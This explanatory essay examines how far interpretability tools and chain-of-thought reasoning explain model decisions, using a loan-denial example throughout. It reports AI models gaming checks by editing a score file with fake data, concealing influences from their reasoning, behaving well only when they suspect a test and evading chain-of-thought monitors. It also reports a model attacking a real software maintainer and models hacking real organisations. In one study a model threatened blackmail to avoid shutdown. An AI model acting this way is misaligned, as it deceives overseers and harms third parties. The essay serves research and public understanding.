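Suppose the bank sends the applicant its diagram, showing a path from "mismatched addresses" to "deny". If the bank has also switched off the "mismatched addresses" features in the original model and the decision changed, she can believe that those features affected it, though other factors may have too.

A diagram's omissions matter most when the decision was close. Suppose the influences towards "approve" add up to 9 and those towards "deny" add up to 10, a margin of 1. A diagram that leaves out 20% of the total influence leaves out 3.8, almost four times the margin. If the applicant's postcode contributed 1.2 of the missing influence towards "deny", the model would have approved the loan without it, but the diagram wouldn't show the postcode at all.

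Repeating the analysis with other reasonable settings would help show whether another analyst would have found a different path, which a more detailed diagram would not settle. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. The bank can also test the diagram by entering the same address in both places on the form. If the model then approves the loan, the applicant has a reason she can act on, and that reason stays true even if a second analyst draws the circuit differently.

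## Do a model's written reasons show why it decided?

If rejected applicants find out why a model denied their loan, it will be from a written explanation, since few will ever see an attribution graph. The model may have written the explanation itself, as a chain of thought before its answer, or researchers may have used a separate tool to turn its activations into words. Both kinds of text read like reasons, but they go wrong in different ways.

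People may not see a model's chain of thought as the model wrote it. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning text instead of the text itself, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning text by default. A loan officer who thinks she is reading the model's reasoning may be reading a summary that leaves out some of what the model wrote.

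### The hint test

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its chain of thought, so researchers give the model a known reason to change its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. A bank could test a loan model the same way by adding a line to an application stating that the branch manager expects a denial. If the model switches from "approve" to "deny" and its reasoning discusses only the applicant's debts, it has left out the probable cause of the change.

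Suppose the bank adds the line to 1,000 forms that the model had approved. Sixty become denials, and the reasoning mentions the manager in 15 of them, a rate of 25%. But a model's answers can vary from run to run. If 10 of the 60 would have changed anyway, the fairer rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Both rates leave out the other 940 forms, although the line may have changed how close the model came to denying many of them.

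Miles Turpin and colleagues used an earlier form of this test in 2023. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they compared similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought. Anthropic tested newer models, trained to reason at length, in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

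*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined the reasoning text and the final answer separately in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open model.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who can read the model's reasoning would find the hint in about 88% of cases, while someone who sees only the answer would find it in about 33%. An applicant's chance of learning what influenced the model therefore depends heavily on whether the company lets anyone read the reasoning.

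The 88% is much higher than the 2025 results, but the models, hints and counting methods were also different. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* looked for keywords, and a model can mention a hint only to dismiss it. "The manager expects a denial, but I will judge the form on its merits" would count as a mention even if the model then did what the manager wanted. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a similar test, the overall rate was 82.6% when graded by keyword matching and a locally run model, and 69.7% when graded by Claude Sonnet. For hints that exploited models' tendency to agree with people, the two methods differed by 43 points. Both ranked the models in much the same order, so the test is better at comparing models than at measuring how faithful any one of them is.

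*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. It questions the test's assumption that a model's internal computation could be written out neatly as a step-by-step story. The objection to the word "unfaithful" is fair, since any short text has to leave things out. But it doesn't help the applicant much, because the manager's remark is the part of the decision she would want to challenge.

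### Reasoning that a model can't do without

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that most practical uses of reasoning text don't require it to be faithful. They depend on how well someone can detect a particular behaviour by reading the text, which the paper calls monitorability. For example, a chain of thought can have many gaps and still reveal a plan to cheat.

The argument is strongest for difficult tasks. A model can do only a limited number of steps internally before it produces its next word. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a version of the hint test with hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The reasoning text then nearly always revealed that the model had used the hint.

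The loan model would probably need to write out its reasoning to find an invented salary by comparing forty bank statements, and that text would be good evidence of how it found the problem. But it can react to a name or a postcode without writing out any steps. Written reasoning is therefore weakest as evidence about discrimination, which is one of the main reasons a regulator might ask for it. Even when the model needs to write out its steps, the text can omit other influences on the decision. The model could correctly add up all forty statements in writing and still decide a borderline case based on the manager's remark, without mentioning it.

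Reasoning text can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that the model's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI thought the risk of evasion might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, which fits the argument about difficult tasks. "Tumbled", in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, is a stronger verb than OpenAI used, but the model's technical documentation does call the decrease "substantial".

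Journalists who look to the research literature for a more cautious view will not always find one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

### Asking a second model

A model's activations may contain information that it never writes down. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, with some extra training. Researchers run the original model on a text, copy its activations and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder characters in a question. If *v* is the copied pattern and *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, the new activation is

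*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling gives the copied pattern the same overall size as the activation already there. The researchers can then ask any question in English, such as whether the applicant has an irregular income.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, in which they answered questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, classified texts (for example, by whether a film review was positive), and predicted the words just before or after a passage. The researchers then tested them on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gave clues to a word it never wrote. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for looking inside models. When the secret was a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. In another test, the models had learned facts about invented people in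 training, such as their favourite food. Given activations from a text containing only the person's name, oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

Finding one secret word in five is useful to a researcher who can check every guess, but an applicant can't check and gets no warning when an answer is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong, were not trained to express uncertainty, and often answer even when their confidence is low.

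*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, so it can be right without having read what the researcher wanted to know. Asked why the model denied a loan, an oracle might infer that the form shows a low income and give that as the reason, which anyone who had read the form could have guessed. An oracle's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles with further training can have blind spots for particular concepts.

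### A list of words

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of words and no sentences. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number coming out of a calculation would change if someone slightly changed each number going in. For each layer of the model, the researchers compute

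*J* = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over 1,000 texts, counting effects on the current word and all later ones. They multiply an activation pattern by *J* and use the model's own last step to convert the result into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the pattern tends to make the model write, now or later.

To check the lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the pattern for its choice, "Soccer", with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across many such swaps, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part worked 59% of the time. Swapping the rest worked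 5% of the time, although it made up about 93% of the representation. The small part of the activity that the lens captures therefore largely determines what the model can report.

This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't make every list an account of a decision. As *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains, the words describe what an activation disposes the model to write across many contexts, not what it will write in this one. The lens also covers only concepts with a single-word name and doesn't show how they fit together. If the list for a loan form contained "bank", "applicant" and "fraud", it wouldn't show who had defrauded whom. The lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and some later ones make no sense either. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the problem to text positions that add a lot of noise to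 the average. Their improved version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor lists.

Some of what a model does barely shows up in the lens. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the part of the activity that the lens reads, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of loan decisions might make them in the same automatic way. The researchers do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

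With the lens, a person has to turn the words into a story. Anthropic's post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which Claude was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "realistic" appeared in the lens as Claude decided to make the edit. According to the post, this probably reflected an intention to make the fake data look plausible. That may be right, especially as "manipulation" appeared while Claude typed the false figures, but the researchers inferred the intention from a single word.

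### Translating there and back

In May, Anthropic had published a tool that gives longer descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation pattern in a few short paragraphs, and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training reduces the average error in the rebuilt pattern, ‖*a* − *â*‖², as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but text replaces the list of features. If the second model can rebuild the pattern well, the description must contain much of the information in it. On the scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the rebuilt patterns scored 0.6 to 0.8.

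The formula doesn't reward a description for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the copies only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to matter. But before the main training, the translators learned to imitate guesses. Claude Opus 4.5 had read hundreds of thousands of snippets of text and written what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of each.

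*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the first guesses matter, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters added a call for the destruction of Carthage to the end of every note, and training removed it within 100 steps. They then trained a translator on false notes written by Claude. It scored 0.68 for its copies, close to the 0.70 of one trained on sensible notes, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. Even with sensible notes, the share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The copies may score well despite the false claims because a few correct words carry most of the information. A translator trained only on the last paragraph of each note, which describes the final word of the text, scored 0.67.

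The model was small and the training data limited, and Anthropic's translator for Claude Opus 4.6 does much better. According to the same post, its claims are right 64% of the time when they are about a text's theme, 28% when they name a person or thing, and 24% when they give a detail such as a quotation. If those rates held for loan forms, a description with four claims about themes, three names and three details would have about four true claims out of ten. The Opus translator's copies were worse than Qwen's, at 0.61, so a good copy does not guarantee a true description.

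All these figures are for claims that someone can check against the text the model was reading. An applicant wants to know how the model interpreted her form, and there is no known correct answer to check that against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text. They also warn that a translator might draw its own inferences and describe something the activations don't contain.

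Used with that caution, the tool has led to discoveries. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had decided early on that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They also tested translations by editing them. In one case, Claude had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation and fed the difference back into the model, the rhyme changed about half the time.

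The translator also found things missing from Claude's written reasoning. The researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, counting a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions suggested this. Ten of 16 evaluations had such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The signs became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected if the signs were real. The exact percentages mean little, though, because with 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm in one description per 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The translator also missed some suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, it detected suspicion less often than Claude expressed it in writing.

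### Sentences in quotation marks

In one of those blackmail transcripts, Claude's written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the translation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The phrase is an excellent quotation for a journalist because it is short and dramatic and needs no diagram. Because it is in the first person, readers will take it for Claude's own words, although another model wrote it. Translating the same activations again could produce a different sentence, and a news story would probably print only one.

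The companies' own wording encourages that reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and the company's post on the Jacobian lens calls it "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying". The law firm Paul, Weiss passed this on in a podcast episode, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*, as a way to "actually read" what is going on inside. Lawyers who advise companies on AI may hear that description without the error rates. Some accounts are more doubtful. Quanta Magazine warned directly under the headline of *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that the science is "far from settled".

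Readers who know that about a quarter of a translator's details are correct still can't do much with that figure, because they can't tell which details are correct and the false ones are just as fluent. A chain of thought is hard to discount for a different reason. Everything in it may be true, yet it may leave out the factor that decided the answer. Participants in the trivia experiment accepted more wrong answers when a paragraph of explanation came with them, but their problem was simpler because they could have looked up the answers.

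Suppose a translator turns the loan model's activations into the sentence "The applicant is hiding a second address." By Anthropic's figures, the general topic of addresses is more likely to be right than the specific claim that she is hiding one. The model may have registered two addresses, and the translator may have added the hiding. A newspaper or the bank's letter would quote the whole sentence without distinguishing the two parts.

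## Can doubt about interpretability go too far?

Doubt about interpretability can go too far because people who test or monitor models can often manage with much less than a rejected applicant, who wants a reliable reason for one particular decision. That is about the most demanding thing anyone asks of interpretability. A loan officer who learns that most of a translator's details are wrong may overlook this difference and ignore everything researchers report from inside a model, as may a regulator who has read that circuits change with the analyst's settings.

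### A suspiciously perfect score

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes what happened in 2025 when Anthropic ran its usual tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, because Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

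More tests of the same kind would not have helped. If a model misbehaves 8% of the time, the chance of 100 clean results in a row is about 1 in 4,000, so 100 clean results would normally be good evidence that the true rate is lower. But if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, those results show only how it behaves in tests.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore intervened inside the model. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that they compared its activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". If *t* is the activation pattern for the test prompt and *r* the pattern for the other one, the difference *t* − *r* roughly represents being in a test. The team subtracted it while the model took the safety tests again, so that each activation *a* became

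*a* − *k*(*t* − *r*)

where *k* sets the strength. Sonnet 4.5 now misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

The original score could have come from either a well-behaved model or one that behaves well because it suspects a test. If Sonnet 4.5 were simply well-behaved, making it less suspicious should not have changed the score. The 8% figure is rough. The subtraction only partly removed the suspicion, so the true rate may be higher. Changing a model's activations can also cause bad behaviour directly, and researchers can check for this by subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size.

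Nanda stresses how simple the method was. It needed no sparse autoencoder or circuit, and nobody had to know how Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test.

A bank's auditor could face the same problem when testing a lending model with pairs of invented loan applications that differ only in the name. If the model could distinguish invented applications from real ones, equal treatment in the audit would not show that it treated real applicants equally. An auditor who dismissed all evidence from inside the model would lose one of the few ways to detect this.

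### The attack on a software maintainer

Investigators can also learn a lot without looking inside a model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

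Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this explained the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the model's progress from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the rules.

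With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. So a lack of information does not explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because the model kept producing bad arguments for continuing. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

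All of this came from the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and a sceptic could fairly cite it as proof that careful experiments don't need interpretability. But the investigation had limits. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacks came with any written reasoning about harm. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation so often that they couldn't trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 raised the same problem, and reading more of the model's text won't solve it.

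On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company first called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and wrote that Claude had believed the targets were part of the simulation. On the forum LessWrong, a reader responding to the news in *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* doubted that anyone could establish what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone, and asked whether Anthropic had used activation oracles or the tool that translates activations into text.

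The doubt was justified. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed, and, as noze points out, contradicted the July explanation. By late October, the July explanation had also drawn criticism for its use in a letter to Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes the letter, which blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" and which the company later walked back. The letter had given legislators a reassuring but wrong account of why a model acted as it did. The LessWrong reader was usefully sceptical, asking for more kinds of evidence, including evidence from inside the model.

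### What the experts disagree about

Amodei, the most prominent optimist, compared the goal of interpretability in his 2025 essay to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in even a very advanced model, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on getting there within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready, so he asked other companies and academics to do more of the research, and governments to require companies to disclose how they test their models. He opposed making the scans compulsory because nobody yet knew what such a law should require.

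Amodei's case for investment doesn't depend on the tools already working well, since every improvement helps somewhat. His evidence that they were approaching that point was weaker. Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model and asked several others to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools, but this doesn't show that those teams would have failed without them. Amodei also stated openly that he has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hoped to sell explainable models to industries that need them.

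About three weeks later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole approach is mistaken. A large model is a complex system, like the weather, and meteorologists do not forecast rain by following every molecule. They also doubted that anyone could compress a model of about a terabyte into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, a billionfold reduction. If that were possible, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. Any summary would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

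Hendrycks and Hiscott listed many disappointing results from interpretability research. In one language model, a neuron's meaning seemed clear until researchers looked at a different set of texts. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled a specific task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns on all this work "roughly nonexistent".

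The argument about compression is a strong objection to a complete explanation of a model but a weaker one to an explanation of a single output, because most of what a language model has learned, such as French grammar and chess openings, has nothing to do with a particular loan decision. The warning about unusual cases still applies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still wanted researchers to look inside models. They recommended starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks has worked on himself. The subtraction that exposed Sonnet 4.5 is close to this approach, so the case supports their argument against the full mechanistic programme. It also counts against citing them to dismiss all internal evidence. The case came after they had judged the returns from interpretability research.

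By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, with progress measured on objective tasks. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving scores for sparse autoencoders without learning whether the tools were useful. They learned more from practical tests such as the one on harmful requests, where a simple probe performed best. Nanda still rates the autoencoders highly for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. The team did not call the more ambitious research useless or ask others to stop.

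Some researchers thought the team had given up too much. One commenter on the post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance what their work would be good for, and feared that demanding results within ten years would discourage such discoveries. Another replied that nearly all progress comes in small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* similarly argues that once researchers compete on practical scores, methods will survive because they score well, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. These disagreements are about how researchers should spend their time, and a bank manager can use a monitor that works without taking a side.

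A year later Anthropic changed course as well. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and Lindsey gives several reasons why the company needed help sooner. Models, particularly Claude Mythos 5.2, were getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning might catch less. There were also more incidents to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

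Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. As of early December 2026, that goal looks hard to meet, because Anthropic's tools still play a supporting role. His forecast that the MRI would take five to ten years remains open until at least 2030.

A tool can be useful well before it is good enough to rely on alone. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, summarised Nanda's view as a hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, combined with other methods, would help people "muddle through". How much a second method adds depends on how many cases it catches that the first one misses. Suppose a monitor that reads an AI agent's written reasoning catches 700 of 1,000 harmful actions, and a monitor that reads its activations catches 600. If their misses are unrelated, 120 actions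 escape both. If the second monitor catches only actions that the first also catches, 300 escape, the same number as with the first monitor alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. A monitor that reads activations might be harder to fool this way, and so might miss different cases, but it would need testing on real incidents.

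### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of the risks its models pose. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, METR published an outside review of that part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

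Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

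Interpretability seems to have played little part in METR's agreement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight main claims, and none is specifically about interpretability. Evidence from inside the models could support one of them, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, because that claim relies partly on Anthropic's alignment assessment. But a conclusion that rests mainly on models' limited capabilities needs little evidence about their hidden aims. It also becomes less reassuring as models improve, and the argument will then have to rely more on evidence about those aims, from inside or outside the models.

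Mowshowitz's heading for the episode, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", includes both METR's doubt and its agreement. Few headlines about interpretability include both. Someone who read only the first half might conclude that METR had found the models dangerous, or trustworthy if they read only the second.

Access affected what reviewers could do. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning. Most readers of a company's safety claims will never have such access, but they can look for outside reviews and check the reasons for a favourable verdict.

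### "Nobody understands these systems"

The opposite popular claim is that AI is a complete mystery, even to the people who build it. Amodei's essay contains a quotable version, "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", but he then qualifies it by saying that nobody knows at a specific or precise level why a model chooses one word over another.

In *The Black Box Myth*, writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) thinks the mystery around AI models benefits the industry. He starts from a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The news site Axios reported the test with a reminder that the inner workings of such models are a black box. But Anthropic's testers had written the scenario, including the affair the model threatened to reveal, and had left it to choose between blackmail and accepting the shutdown. It chose blackmail in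 84% of runs. Salvaggio objects that the black box is about statistics, not ethics, and that stories like this make an uncontrolled product seem awe-inspiring instead of shoddy.

He also separates interpretability from transparency. A company can disclose its training data, its hidden instructions to the model, and the rules it uses to filter prompts and answers without understanding a single neuron. He recalls that years ago, campaigners who complained about black boxes wanted to know what banks were using to automate loan decisions. When a company withholds this kind of information, he writes, it is "just a policy decision" and not a black box.

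Salvaggio is largely right about responsibility. AISI switched on the internet access that let Mythos 5 reach real people, and it ran the model without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's general-release models. Investigators established both facts without interpretability research. Likewise, a bank chooses its model, the information on its form and whether a loan officer can overrule a denial. The claim that "nobody understands AI" doesn't excuse the bank from explaining those choices, or from rerunning an applicant's form with a higher income to see whether the answer changes.

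He is less convincing when he writes that we know how language models work because they produce text that suits the prompt. That fits part of what Järviniemi and colleagues found, since a model asked about harm might well answer about harm, while a model given a half-finished attack continues it. But every model produces text that suits the prompt, so this cannot explain why six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked and the other did not. A government deciding which model to give access to its networks needs to know about that difference.

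Companies can also benefit from explanations that involve no mystery. In July 2026 Anthropic pointed to a misconfiguration, an ordinary human error, and that explanation made its models look better than they deserved. Because it wanted lighter rules for open models, Andreessen Horowitz told governments that the black box problem was solved. Readers can't tell whether a claim is true from who benefits, but knowing who benefits can give them good reason to look for evidence from someone else.

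### What each mistake costs

Suppose a bank's AI agent prepares 1,000 loan files and invents a figure for a missing payslip in 100 of them. A monitor that reads the agent's activations flags 60 of those 100 files, along with 45 of the other 900. A flagged file has a 57% chance of containing an invented figure, and an unflagged file has about a 4.5% chance. Checking a file takes an hour and always reveals any invented figure. The table gives the total time lost, in hours, depending on how much trouble each missed figure causes later.

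| | Each missed figure costs 15 hours | Each missed figure costs 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check no files | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Check only flagged files | 705 | 1,305 |
| Check every file | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A manager who believes that nobody can learn anything from inside a model will ignore the monitor's flags. If each missed figure wastes 15 hours, he loses at least 295 hours, and more than twice that if he decides checking is hopeless and does none. A manager who believes the monitor shows what the agent is really doing will check only the flagged files. If each missed figure wastes 30 hours, she loses 305 hours by leaving 40 invented figures in the other files.

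To choose well, either manager would need to know that the monitor misses 40 of every 100 invented figures. The bank can measure that rate by checking a random sample of unflagged files, without settling whether AI is a black box.

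## What would an accurate public claim say?

Public claims about interpretability rarely include a number as useful as a monitor's miss rate. A writer who checks the original paper for one may find that the paper's own wording is too strong.

### Strong wording in research papers

In February 2026 Joshi and colleagues published the pilot audit that found such wording in roughly half of the claims it examined. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose a feature for irregular income is active on 200 of 1,000 loan forms. The model denies 120 of those 200 (60%) and 240 of the other 800 (30%). The feature predicts denials, which is an association. To learn whether it also affects them, researchers have to intervene by switching it off on the same 200 forms. If the model then denies 110, they can write, for those forms,

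P(deny | feature active) = 0.60

P(deny | do(feature off)) = 0.55

where "do" marks something the researchers changed themselves. The feature has an effect, but removing it closes only 5 of the 30 percentage points between the two groups. Most of the association probably comes from something that goes along with irregular income, such as a short employment history.

The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns a single case, such as whether one particular applicant among the 120 would have got her loan with the feature switched off. The averages suggest that about one in 12 would have, but they don't show whether she is one of them. To find out, someone has to rerun her form and decide what to hold fixed, such as whether later features may change in response. Joshi and colleagues consider this kind of evidence exceptionally hard to obtain.

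For each of 186 claims in 50 papers, the audit recorded the rung the method could reach and the rung the wording implied. A probe counted as association, and switching off part of a model counted as intervention. The verb "predicts" was on the bottom rung, "causally affects" on the middle one, and "encodes" and "performs" on the top one. If a paper detected race with a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" race, its wording would be two rungs above its method.

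Of the 186 claims, 185 were scored, and 99 of those (53.5%) were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, 23 of them by two rungs. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Papers about circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%. Applied papers more often describe how well a method performed, as in "probes fail to generalise", and avoid verbs about what happens inside the model. A press officer could do the same without learning causal theory.

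The 53.5% figure is rough. Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods, without formally stratifying the sample, so it may not represent the field. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and graded the claims under human oversight. When the same model graded them again with fixed instructions, the figure fell to 41.9%. Across seven language models it ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The audit also counted "may encode" as "encodes", although it noted an explicit hedge in only three of the 99 claims.

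The paper classifies the verb "encodes" inconsistently. Its grading instructions put the word on the top rung of the causal ladder, but its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, the bottom rung. If specialists in causal language can classify the same word both ways, a journalist has little chance of guessing which meaning a researcher intends. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy.

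### Stating assumptions and grading claims

Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to state the assumptions behind their claims, as economists do. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why it is fair to compare people who joined with people who didn't, for example by assuming that both groups would have earned the same without the scheme. Economists still argue about such claims, but they know which assumption to dispute.

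Under the proposal, a paper would state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. It would list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one or describe what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Lin and Liu apply this to a well-known circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The assumptions would include that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that replacing activations doesn't switch on a normally inactive route.

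Lin and Liu checked 30 abstracts and found that between 19 and 26, depending on the rule used, offered a good test score in place of an argument about causes, though the two coders often disagreed. They also accept that researchers might fill the new section with boilerplate. But even one short, honest statement of an assumption would improve many press releases, such as "This assumes that no other part of the model can do the same job."

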